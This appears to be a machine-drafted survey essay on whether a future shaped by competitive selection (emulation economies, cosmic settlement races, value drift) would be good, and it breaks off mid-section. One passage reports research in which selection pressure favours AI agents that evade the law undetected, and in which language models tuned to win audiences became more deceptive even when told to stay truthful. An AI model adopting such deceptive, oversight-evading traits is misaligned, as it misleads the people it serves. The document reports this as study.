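# Judging the moral worth of a future shaped by competitive selection

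## What a future shaped by competition is, and why its worth is disputed

A competitive future is one in which rivalry among people, firms, states or digital minds determines how the world develops, with a result almost nobody would have chosen. What our descendants are like, what they want and how well they live would depend on which ways of living outlast and outgrow the rest. Economists, philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence have debated this possibility since at least the 1990s and disagree about whether it would be good, bad or neither.

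One view is that a thriving descendant civilization has great value whatever its members care about. The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to this view. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that future artificial minds are literally our descendants. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of this has been in culture, not DNA. In his view, minds that inherit our culture therefore continue our line, and we should leave them free to choose what they become.

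The opposite view is that a world without our values would contain almost nothing of worth, even if it were rich and clever. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for decades on the dangers of AI, gave an early version of this view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future must inherit human morals in detail to avoid this outcome, because human value has many dimensions and losing a single one can sometimes ruin everything. A mind with nearly all our values except the dislike of repetition might find its best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind without the wish that feelings be about something real may go on feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.

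Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson holds the pure form of the view. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could not share, as long as they inherited human values. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares doubt that it matters much whether our descendants have two eyes or five; they want people who care about one another and live full lives. Hanson expects AIs to inherit laughter, friendship, art and law from us. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three of Hanson's conversations with critics, including one in which Hanson concedes that a vast uniformity would disappoint him. A good part of their disagreement is therefore about predicting how much of what both men like would arise without anyone steering towards it.

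Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that if we can infer little about what a mind will later want from the process that formed it, and if joy is rare among possible minds, then the same gloomy conclusion follows for any descendants whom selection changes, including fully human ones. He thinks joy is probably common. A reader's comment under the original post compares unsteered change to random edits of an engine's blueprint, which will stop the engine, whereas a knowledgeable engineer can alter it and keep it running. Competition fits neither case very well, because it is not random, since what wins stays, but it also has no engineer's purpose behind it. The worth of a future shaped by competition therefore depends a great deal on how closely what wins matches what is worth having.

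### The definition, and the case of farming

This report uses "competitive future" for what Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls an "evolutionary future". In such a future, competition leaves the world persistently and significantly different from anything the previously dominant actors would have deliberately chosen. A compromise that only half satisfies everyone still counts as chosen if those actors might have agreed to it. A world with markets and elections also counts as chosen if somebody set it up on purpose. Assadi excludes extinction, although a nuclear war may also result from a failure to cooperate, and considers only cases where humanity survives and uncontrolled competition continues.

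He defines such a future without judging whether it is good or bad, and leaves that question to later work. A future that nobody chose may still be worth choosing. Whether it would involve value erosion is a separate question. Allan Dafoe uses that term for the loss of what we value because competition penalizes whoever spends resources on it.

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, according to anthropological work by Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert that Assadi cites. Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether to farm, and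 Assadi thinks most of them would probably have decided against it. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake because nobody chose it.

This is fair evidence that competition can spread a way of life that leaves people worse off, though Assadi claims only that his reading of the record is plausible. It is weaker evidence about how such changes turn out in the long run. He also notes that most people alive today are richer, live longer and suffer less from infectious disease than nearly everyone before them. It is hard to see how an industrial world could have arisen among foragers. A judge would have condemned the shift to farming a few centuries after the first harvests, but might not condemn it today.

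Competition could fix the long-run future in two ways. First, if technology one day stops advancing, the practices that win at that level of technology may keep winning indefinitely. Second, competition may change what agents want. Stopping competition later would not restore the old course, because the agents who then get to choose would already have wants shaped by it. Change in what agents care about over generations, whatever its cause, is called value drift.

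### Selection without genes

Natural selection needs variation among the members of a population, inheritance of their traits, and differential reproduction, meaning that some traits lead to more copies than others. Biologists usually credit this list to Richard Lewontin. None of the three conditions requires DNA. Firms, for example, differ in how they hire and set prices, their staff pass on routines, and profitable firms expand or are imitated while others close. Cultures, in Lantz's paraphrase of Hanson, spread by persisting, growing and being copied.

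Hanson applies the same reasoning to whole communities and work teams in *On Evolved Values*. He adds that helping to spread the colour purple counts as winning only if it also helps the rest of the package that promotes purple (your habits, institutions and children) to reproduce faster than its rivals. Otherwise the package will shrink, and then purple will too.

Software meets the conditions more literally than firms do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and treats a model adapted from another as its offspring. Its analysis suggests that mutation there is fast and directed, though it can trace only the descent that developers recorded. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) points out that selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that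 AI systems might one day pass through many generations in minutes. He expects selection pressure to reward undesirable traits. For example, an agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose rule is "never break the law", and will generally do better.

Some experimental evidence supports that worry. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The pattern appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. But the audiences were simulated, and the pressure came from training rather than from a population of models competing to survive, so the experiment illustrates one link in Hendrycks's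 argument and leaves the others untested.

A future shaped by selection can still be one that people choose. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted by a commenter under a repost of Hanson's essay, gives the example of dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most are meek and friendly because breeders decide which ones have puppies. Boudry thinks AI systems are in the same position, since people decide which ones to develop and release. But the people who develop AI also compete with each other. Early farmers chose what to plant without any of them deciding that the world should farm. Similarly, if a company that selects for gentle products loses its customers to one that does not, people still make each decision, but nobody controls the overall direction.

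### Copied minds, single powers and fixed values

Much of the literature relies on a technology that does not exist, the emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes one possible procedure: freeze the brain, slice it, scan the slices, reconstruct the map of neurons and their connections, and run the model on a computer. Copying an emulation would produce another adult at once, so a population of them might double in days or less. Inheritance would be nearly perfect and reproduction would cost almost nothing, so competition among emulations is the standard case for studying selection at full strength.

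The main alternative is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. It may be a world government but need not be. A multipolar world has several independent powers and none above them. Lock-in occurs when a set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time. Assadi describes how advanced AI might achieve this. Such systems need not age or die, digital error correction could preserve complicated instructions, and operators could reset a system whose goals had drifted. A singleton could lock in its values on purpose. Competition could also cause lock-in without anyone intending it, if one set of practices kept winning.

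### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not it brings them pleasure. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, make a life better even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys them. Assessments of the far future often leave open which theory is right. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, for example, defines welfare broadly enough to include pleasure, satisfied preferences and more complex values, and counts a state of the world as good if it is good for the individuals in it.

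The three theories mostly agree about ordinary lives, since people tend to want friends and enjoy having them. Selection or design could create beings about whom the theories disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each at its maximum forever. They call this a tragedy compared with what might have been, though a strict hedonist has reason to call it close to the best possible outcome. A less extreme hypothetical case is more useful because the answer is less obvious. In this case, a trillion digital workers, copies of a few originals, earn just enough to keep running and make more copies. They are content and care about little but work. On a desire theory, they are doing very well. A hedonist will ask how strong their contentment is and how much pain lies beneath it, and someone who believes in objective goods will notice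 that they lack friendships.

### Four questions that people confuse

The first thing to ask about a competitive future is whether it is likely. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its rivals and keep control of its own affairs. If nothing else could prevent it, then

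P(competitive future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each factor is set at one half for illustration, the chance is at least one in eight, before allowing for the possibility that humanity dies out first. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to stop the competition. The estimate doesn't show whether such a future would be good or bad. Bostrom presents his dystopian scenarios without claiming that they will come true.

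Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian" for the view that past progress, from microbes to minds to modern medicine, gives us good grounds to trust evolution with the future. He replies that the progress may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, the only observers would be on the rest, looking back at a record just like ours. Even if the progress wasn't luck, the trend may not continue.

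Whether the future would be good for those who live in it is a separate question, and theories of well-being bear on it. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Derek Parfit ended the last book published in his lifetime by asking whether the good in all future history will outweigh the suffering. Parfit leaned towards yes, without much argument.

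Whether the future is good by our standards is a separate question. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that our descendants would soon have very different values even without AI, and that most people would have voted against most past changes had they understood what was coming. Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, stresses Hanson's further claim that past values changed mainly through competition and contingency, and much less through rational reflection. If all of this is true, people would dislike the future, but its inhabitants could still be very happy. Their happiness would not prove our dislike mistaken. Hanson replies in Quillette that natural selection does not support favouring one's own generation over later ones, but this does not help. In Lantz's paraphrase, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answers that moral reasoning has to decide whom we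 should favour, and that evolution cannot.

The judgment also depends on what the alternatives are, and Hanson argues largely from this comparison. He expects that a civilization which controlled its descendants tightly enough to prevent deep change would stay in one solar system and slowly decay, and he prefers strange descendants spread over a million galaxies. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about nearly everything that would be lost and still side with Hanson if the only way to prevent the loss were a permanent global tyranny.

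Each step of the assessment depends on the results of the one before. The first step is to describe the outcome in enough detail to judge it, including who lives there, what they do and what they own. The next is to estimate how much of what we value could survive the competition for resources, and how the inhabitants would feel. Their lives then have to be added up, which is hard when there are a trillion of them and each is only slightly good. The choice of standard becomes pressing only then. The standard could be our present values, the values we would hold after reflection, moral truth if there is any, or the inhabitants' own wishes. The final step is to compare the result with extinction and with a single order that fixes its values permanently.

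## The scenarios to be judged

Writers have described several possible futures, and a verdict on one may not hold for another. Some of these futures contain no conscious beings. Others contain trillions of people who are poor and busy but would say they are glad to exist.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom calls his first scenario the Mindless Outsourcers. Some people become emulations and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience then advances until engineers can isolate a single faculty, such as arithmetic or language, and connect it to faculties from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, which creates pressure to standardize. An emulation with accounts to do rents an arithmetic module instead of keeping its own. Later it hires a language module to phrase its thoughts, and in the end it hands its personal decisions to an executive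 module that scans its goals and manages its assets. Emulations that keep doing these things themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

The resulting society might be more intelligent and complex than anything alive today, yet contain no one who feels anything. Bostrom compares its members to corporations and to pieces of brain tissue. A corporation is complex, but we do not suppose that it feels anything beyond what its staff feel. A surgeon who removes a diseased piece of brain does not wrong the piece. A world made up entirely of such things would be rich, but no one would be there to enjoy it. Bostrom objects to this outcome because the machines would feel nothing, not because they would replace biological humans. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

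He admits that modules may have to fit each other so closely that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind, which would weaken his case. He answers that human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and that the best design may change once engineers can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them. This is a good reason to doubt that human-like minds will survive, but it does not show that consciousness would disappear with them. The scenario assumes that a colony of modules is not conscious, though it might be conscious in some unfamiliar way.

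In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what people do for its own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and parenting. We enjoy these things because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and Bostrom asks why we should expect them to keep helping. The fittest way of life might be continuous, repetitive drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

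### Why the present may be a poor guide

Bostrom (2009) begins his supporting argument by claiming that humanity is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited desires do not maximize reproduction in current conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave us a desire for sex and an affection for children, but no great desire for descendants as such. If technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve either a direct wish for offspring or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Culture could raise birth rates sooner. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, average nine children per woman. Bostrom adds that in such an unchanging world, the economist Thomas Malthus would eventually be proved right that higher wages lead workers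 to raise more children, which drives wages back down.

Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for two centuries, partly because people want few children and partly because a child takes years to grow up. Copying emulations removes that delay. Suppose the economy doubles every four weeks and the number of emulations doubles every week. After four weeks the economy is twice as large and the population sixteen times as large, so income per head has fallen to an eighth. A programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long. Even if settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light, the resources they reached would grow only as a power of time, while unchecked copying would increase the population exponentially. Income stops falling at subsistence level, where emulations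 can no longer afford to make copies often.

This part of the argument is strong as long as nothing limits copying, but it covers only income, not how people at subsistence spend their days. Poverty rules out activities that do not pay for themselves, though there is one well-known reason to think play and art might.

Many seemingly useless activities are signals that are hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can sustain its tail, and only someone quick-witted can be reliably funny. If future agents still have qualities to advertise, they may go on dancing and joking. Bostrom thinks this is possible but gives three reasons not to rely on it. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, and emulations reproduce by copying. More efficient methods of proof may also replace display. Banks already rely on a borrower's financial statements rather than an expensive watch, and a future auditor might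 inspect a mind directly. Finally, much extravagant display has no value in itself. At their potlatch ceremonies, for example, the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest competed for standing by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

Bostrom calls conscious agents that still pursue love, play and art for their own sake "eudaemonic". Competitors could beat them in two ways. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up matter and energy that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

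Eudaimonic agents could hold a shrinking share of the economy and still have more than they do today. One per cent of an economy a thousand times the size of ours would be ten times our whole economy. Bostrom allows that agents who feel nothing could benefit eudaimonic ones on balance if they enlarged the total enough. How bad a shrinking share would be therefore depends on whether we compare the eudaimonic agents' future resources with what they have today or with what they might have had.

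### Hanson's emulation economy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies standard economics and social science to a world in which emulations, or "ems", have become cheap. Hanson assumes that emulations arrive well before anyone can write software with human-level ability, and that brains remain too poorly understood for engineers to make more than a limited set of tweaks. These assumptions keep this world from becoming Bostrom's first scenario. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Slate Star Codex (2016), objected that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, while Hanson put emulations about a century away. Progress since then has favoured the objection. The book is still useful for judging such a world because it describes in detail who would live there and how.

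Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan. Once employers can choose among copies of a thousand people, with a thousand useful tweaks, he expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of renting the hardware. In his scenario, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he named a smaller group, saying that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Ems typically run at a thousand times human speed and work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience.

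Most emulations are "spurs", copies that begin work in the morning and either end or retire when the task is done. Alexander describes how a firm could let one emulation spend every day on holiday, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work the copies for twenty-four hours and then delete them. Every copy would remember a life of leisure, yet at any moment 99.9% of the workforce would be at work. Anyone who judges such lives has to decide whether to count what the workers remember or what they spend their time doing.

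Poverty in this world need not involve hunger, sickness or dirt, and the inhabitants spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson believes that most of them would be content. Their culture is closer to that of farmers than to ours, with more religion, hierarchy and devotion to work. They may care less about art, sex and parenting, but he thinks they are unlikely to lose any large human capacity altogether, because brains are so hard to redesign. He expects demand for romance to persist. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, so they live on their investments. Their total wealth rises quickly, but their share of the world's wealth falls. The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, and Hanson does not claim to know what follows.

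Alexander thinks the tweaks would not stay limited. He imagines a series of scenarios that starts with the present world, followed by emulations with leisure and then emulations without it. Next, employers keep their workers permanently on something like a stimulant and control their pleasure centres, so that nobody can think of anything except the task at hand. The last scenario is what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he attributes to the writer Nick Land, though he is unsure he has read Land correctly. In it, firms run by algorithms dig ore to build machines that they sell to other firms run by algorithms, and no one is left to benefit. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this world and one full of heavily tweaked emulations.

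### The race for the stars

Hanson's other scenario is set much further off. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. Each seed that lands grows a colony, which then launches seeds of its own. Technology has stopped improving and the settlers vary in what they want. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, because it is hard to enforce a claim against rivals travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light. At the front of the wave, where every oasis ahead is still empty, the expected number of new colonies that each colony founds is

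G = R / (C × A).

R is the amount of resources a colony has for seeds when it launches them, C is the amount one more seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive.

Suppose G is greater than one at the front. Some colonists could then launch a little sooner or aim a little further, accept a lower G, and still grow in number. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until G falls to one, when each colony's seeds produce one new colony on average and the settlers have turned all their capacity for growth into speed.

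In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson describes the settlers as spending little on luxuries that could have gone into growth or travel, and neglecting what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Their lives are as hard as those of most wild plants and animals and of most people who lived at subsistence. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in such lives. He says little about their minds, so a judge learns almost nothing about how it feels to be one of them. Those minds could be far larger or smaller than ours, and a seed might carry one mind or the information to build trillions.

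The region behind the front may matter more, since most of the settled volume will eventually lie there. In 1998 Hanson expected it to be nearly deserted, with a few stragglers hurrying to catch up and a great deal left unused. According to the later essay, however, people who stay behind can fill the region if colonies divert even a tiny fraction of their resources to them. They can also hold it, because conquering a developed oasis would take more resources than the oasis is worth. The race selects only weakly against leaving such people behind, so their way of life could be more or less arbitrary (they might be sculptors or torturers), at least until local competition begins to shape it. Most of a universe settled by ruthless competition might therefore belong to beings whose character the competition did little to determine.

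Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He declined to praise or condemn the result, saying his attitude would depend on the realistic alternatives.

### One verdict for several worlds

The scenarios differ on four features that bear on their worth.

| Scenario | Consciousness | Welfare | Values | Share of resources |
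|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's mindless outsourcers | None | None, as nobody is there | No one left to hold any | Nearly all with unconscious systems |
| Bostrom's all-work world | Yes | Mood left open; little play, love or art | Work above all | Eudaimonic agents have none, or a shrinking part |
| Hanson's emulation economy | Treated as human | Poor, but no hunger or sickness; content, he believes | Recognizably human, with more weight on work and religion | Biological humans' share falls as their total rises |
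| Heavily tweaked emulations, as in Slate Star Codex | In doubt | Perhaps constant artificial pleasure | The task at hand | Nearly all goes back into growth |
| Hanson's frontier settlers | Left open | Hard lives, possibly happy | Speed and expansion | The best of each oasis, soon spent |
| Hanson's settlers behind the front | Left open | Left open | Largely arbitrary | The leftovers, over most of the settled volume |

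The usual error is to judge one row and apply the verdict to all of them. Someone whom Hanson persuades that emulations would live well may conclude that competition is harmless, but good lives in the third row don't make competition harmless in the first, where there are no lives. The error is just as easy to make in the other direction. One reviewer, whom MIT IDE quoted to Hanson, called his scenario a "dystopian, hellish cyberworld", which describes some of the other rows better than Hanson's.

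Hanson and Alexander partly talked past each other in this way. Alexander disliked the ordinary emulation economy, but his doubt that consciousness would mean anything applied only to the world of heavy tweaks. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson took him to be saying that work-focused people have no moral value. He replied that Alexander, who has a demanding job and also writes long essays, is the sort of person an emulation economy would copy, pretty much as he is. He added that breaks make workers more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love helps people build useful relationships. All of that may be true of Hanson's early emulation era, but it doesn't answer Alexander's verdict on drugged specialists who cannot think about anything but their work. A world of such specialists could be worthless even if a world of people like Alexander were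 splendid.

Their real disagreement is over whether the first world would turn into the second. One reason it might, given in a reader's comment under Hanson's reply, is that a modified emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry, so finding the modification would be profitable. This supports Alexander's view of the pace of change more than his view of its direction, because the cheapest good worker would not necessarily be the dullest.

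### The copied workers

In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers who can copy anyone would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. He thought the entire analysis depended on who gets emulated, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that human workers already vary a great deal. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Working twelve hours a day with no days off comes to 84 hours a week, which is higher but still comparable. Hanson expects emulations to be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are, but finds the extreme version implausible.

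The trillion digital workers of the earlier hypothetical case, the copied workers for short, are close to the extreme version. They are emulations of a few hundred people. If there were five hundred originals, each would have two billion copies. The workers earn a subsistence income, work nearly all their waking hours and say they like it. They do not care about art, romance or posterity. The case assumes that they are conscious, because otherwise it would be Bostrom's first scenario. It leaves open whether they feel the way they say they do, and who owns the hardware they rent.

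The scenarios are not a forecast. Hanson expects romance to survive and his emulations to have some leisure, and Bostrom does not say that his drudges enjoy their work. The combination is useful because it removes the easiest objections. Nobody is enslaved or complains, so a judge who still finds something wrong has to say what it is.

The copied workers' indifference to posterity needs some explanation. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) asked whether selection would leave our descendants wanting what we want, and in *On Evolved Values* he predicted that with enough selection they would knowingly value having more descendants. He later softened this prediction in *More On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias. The values people declare in public serve largely to impress others and attract allies, so those values may stay closer to ours even if something deeper in the mind pursues long-term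 influence. The copied workers lack even this deeper drive, and they can thrive without it only while someone else decides who gets copied. An employer copies a worker because she does the job well, whether or not she cares about having a billion successors. If emulations made that decision themselves, the ones who wanted more copies would soon outnumber those who didn't care.

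## How much that we value could survive the competition for resources

Agents who want roughly what we want may survive the competition, and how much good they do will depend on how much matter and energy they end up with. We can express the value of the outcome as a percentage of the most that could be achieved. It is 100% if all reachable resources support rich and happy lives, and 50% if these agents hold half the resources and the other half produces nothing good or bad. If the other half produces misery, the figure is below 50%. This measure assumes that twice the resources yield twice the value, so it will not suit anyone who thinks a million happy planets are hardly better than a thousand.

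### Racing first and spending afterwards

In a hopeful 2012 argument, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, imagines two neighbouring civilizations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy, interesting lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or more suffering than happiness. Shulman thinks the Locusts would have almost no advantage in a race for what Hanson called the cosmic commons, even though they devote no resources to happiness. The Eudaimonians can also expand at close to full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start devoting resources to welfare.

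Until that point, the only extra thing the Eudaimonians carry is an instruction about what to do at the end. Shulman assumes that both sides send self-replicating probes. Each probe needs fuel, engines, shielding and factories, as well as software, star charts and technical knowledge that might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add one part in a billion to this data. Since the rest of the probe may be far heavier than its data storage, he suggests the loss of speed could be as small as one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years. Light crosses that gap of 0.01 light-years in under four days, and chance events such as a meteorite strike would matter far more.

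If the two sides start level, each ends up with about half the reachable universe. Shulman says that an even split without waste could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly, which is much better than one would expect from Bostrom's scenarios. But racing well only preserves the share the Eudaimonians already have. Hanson made a similar point in a comment to Shulman, saying that patient agents who control a large part of the front at the beginning can control a large part of the unburned resources at the end. If they start with 1% of the front, they should expect to finish with about 1%.

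### When the conditions fail

The speed penalty is negligible only because the number of reachable galaxies is limited. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so probes could get only to those within some billions of light-years. Of all Shulman's conditions, this limit has the best support from physics. If there were no limit, the same penalty would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind after a journey of a trillion trillion light-years. The Locusts would surround them, and the Eudaimonian share would fall towards zero, although they might keep a region billions of light-years across.

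The instruction must also survive copying, and Shulman expects digital error correction to preserve it. But even a low failure rate would add up over many stops. If one lineage in a hundred lost the instruction at each stop and became Locust-like, about 37% would still have it after a hundred stops, and the Eudaimonians' half would have shrunk to about 18%. After a thousand stops, fewer than one lineage in twenty thousand would still have it.

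Hanson accepted that the strategy could work, but his main doubt was that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. In his own model of the frontier, Hanson expects an intense race to favour settlers who fall behind and then gamble on catching up, because lineages that give up too easily leave few descendants near the front. A Eudaimonian probe would have to keep racing just as persistently for billions of years and then stop at the right moment. If the Eudaimonians settled down after covering half the distance, they would hold only an eighth of the volume they could have had, and their share would fall from 50% to about 6%. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. This is a good answer for the journey, but it doesn't address the need for somebody to build such a probe in the first place.

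Another commenter asked why anyone would spend resources to create happiness billions of light-years away. Shulman answered that launching the first probes would require mobilizing huge resources, and that it would be hard to rally people around a plan to build Locusts. Probes that later do something useful could give their backers defence, scientific information and even resources sent back from nearby stars. The commenter also worried that the probes might suffer, with every failed probe experiencing something like starvation. Shulman thought this would change the total little, because a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. The commenter conceded that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

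The Eudaimonians also have to hold on to the resources they reach. In Hanson's model, attackers lose more than they gain by conquest, but he allows that long-distance weapons capable of destroying a settlement might be feasible. A rival who wants the resources gains nothing by destroying them, but one who only wants the Eudaimonians gone might do it. Shulman pointed out that owners who might lose their resources could still use them quickly. They would give up the extra computation that the same energy would support if they waited trillions of years for the universe to cool.

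In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith was surprised at how confidently people tell him that defenders would have the advantage in space warfare. A commenter under the talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80% and concluded that leaving the Locusts alone would lose about 20% of the value in expectation. The commenter assumes that the Eudaimonians would keep everything if defence is easy and nothing otherwise. If they would hold only half the universe when defence is easy, their expected share is 40%.

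### How much the race burns

Shulman's tiny penalty covers only the weight of the instruction. Locusts may also be willing to burn more fuel. Carlsmith imagines them arriving in a new galaxy and burning it to travel 1% faster towards the next one, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to use the galaxy, even to make paper clips. Bargaining may stop rivals from wasting resources they all want, but Locusts value burning resources for its own sake. Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources at first, as long as this increased the amount they could eventually turn into good lives, and would cut back as the universe filled up.

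A toy model from an online discussion of this question gives a sense of what is at stake. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses an amount *c* of the first galaxy to burn and wins a part of the second in proportion to what it burned. Player A therefore ends up with

(0.5 − *c*<sub>A</sub>) + *c*<sub>A</sub> / (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>).

If both players want to keep as much as possible, each burns 0.25 and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, so the contest destroys a quarter of the total. If player B is instead a Locust, which puts no value on keeping anything, it burns its entire 0.5. Player A's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which leaves it with about 0.59 of a galaxy, or 29% of the original two. If A also burned everything, it would win half of the second galaxy but keep nothing of the first, which is worse. Matching a Locust is worthwhile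 only while there are further galaxies to win.

The model may overstate how useful fuel is. Near the speed of light, each increase in speed takes more energy and gains less distance. Raising a probe from 99.9% to 99.99% of light speed takes more than three times the energy and puts it about nine million light-years ahead after ten billion years, if we ignore the expansion of space. That is farther than the nearest large galaxy and far more than Shulman's 0.01 light-years. Going to 99.999% roughly triples the energy again but gains only 900,000 light-years. People who expect little burning assume that probes can get close enough to light speed with a small fraction of the available energy. Others reply that the racers would use the rest for more probes and warships. Shulman's 50% depends more on this dispute than on the weight of the instruction.

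### Whether selection favours selfishness

Shulman begins with Eudaimonians already competing, but selection might have removed people like them long before then. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2013 that it is essentially a mistake to expect, as many people do, that competition will strip away empathy until only self-interest is left. Agents who care about the future have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, whatever they want the future to contain. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will first secure resources, to keep a rival from filling it with copies of himself.

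Christiano gives two reasons why history looks different. Animals, including humans, seldom plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution has relied on short-sighted drives that happen to make them multiply. People also cannot reliably pass on their values. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire from the general population, whose values gradually replace those of its founder. If future agents could plan well and choose the values of their successors, selection would mainly favor patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about government a century from now will use their influence for that instead of for victories today. Over a thousand years, concern for one's own comfort would lose influence to concern for the distant future.

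The copied workers don't care about posterity and have no savings, so on this argument they would never have much influence. The owners of the hardware would decide what happens. If they are patient and generous, the rent from a trillion workers might pay for much of what we value. If they spend it all on more hardware and more workers, nothing we value would survive except whatever is good in the workers' own lives.

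Christiano also asked what patient people would want. He expected people's long-term wishes to resemble the moral views they state today and to become more alike with reflection. He thought that if bargaining succeeded, the resulting mixture of values would be worse than his own by perhaps a factor of ten, and probably not by a factor of a thousand. A factor of ten would mean keeping about 10% of the value.

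Much of Christiano's optimism rests on the further claim that deliberate efforts to do good create far more value than self-interest does. Selfish people have little reason to create large populations, or to make sure that new minds are capable of happiness. They might fill the world with automation that feels nothing, or with minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Christiano therefore expects altruists to produce most of the value, even with only 1% of the resources. For this to be true, each unit of their resources must do more than 99 times as much good as a unit held by anyone else. That is plausible if everyone else builds unfeeling machines, but much less plausible if they raise happy families.

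Even if the claim is true, it may be little comfort. If the altruists use their 1% of resources perfectly and the other 99% produces nothing of value, the altruists will have created all the value that exists, but 99% of the possible value will still be lost.

### Patience without kindness

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale, published a critique by Neil Crawford. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divides Christiano's argument into three premises. People who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it. Their values will be only modestly worse than Christiano's. And if both of these things are true, the future will be good. He challenges all three, using a standard equation from evolutionary game theory to test the second:

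d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub> (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *f̄*).

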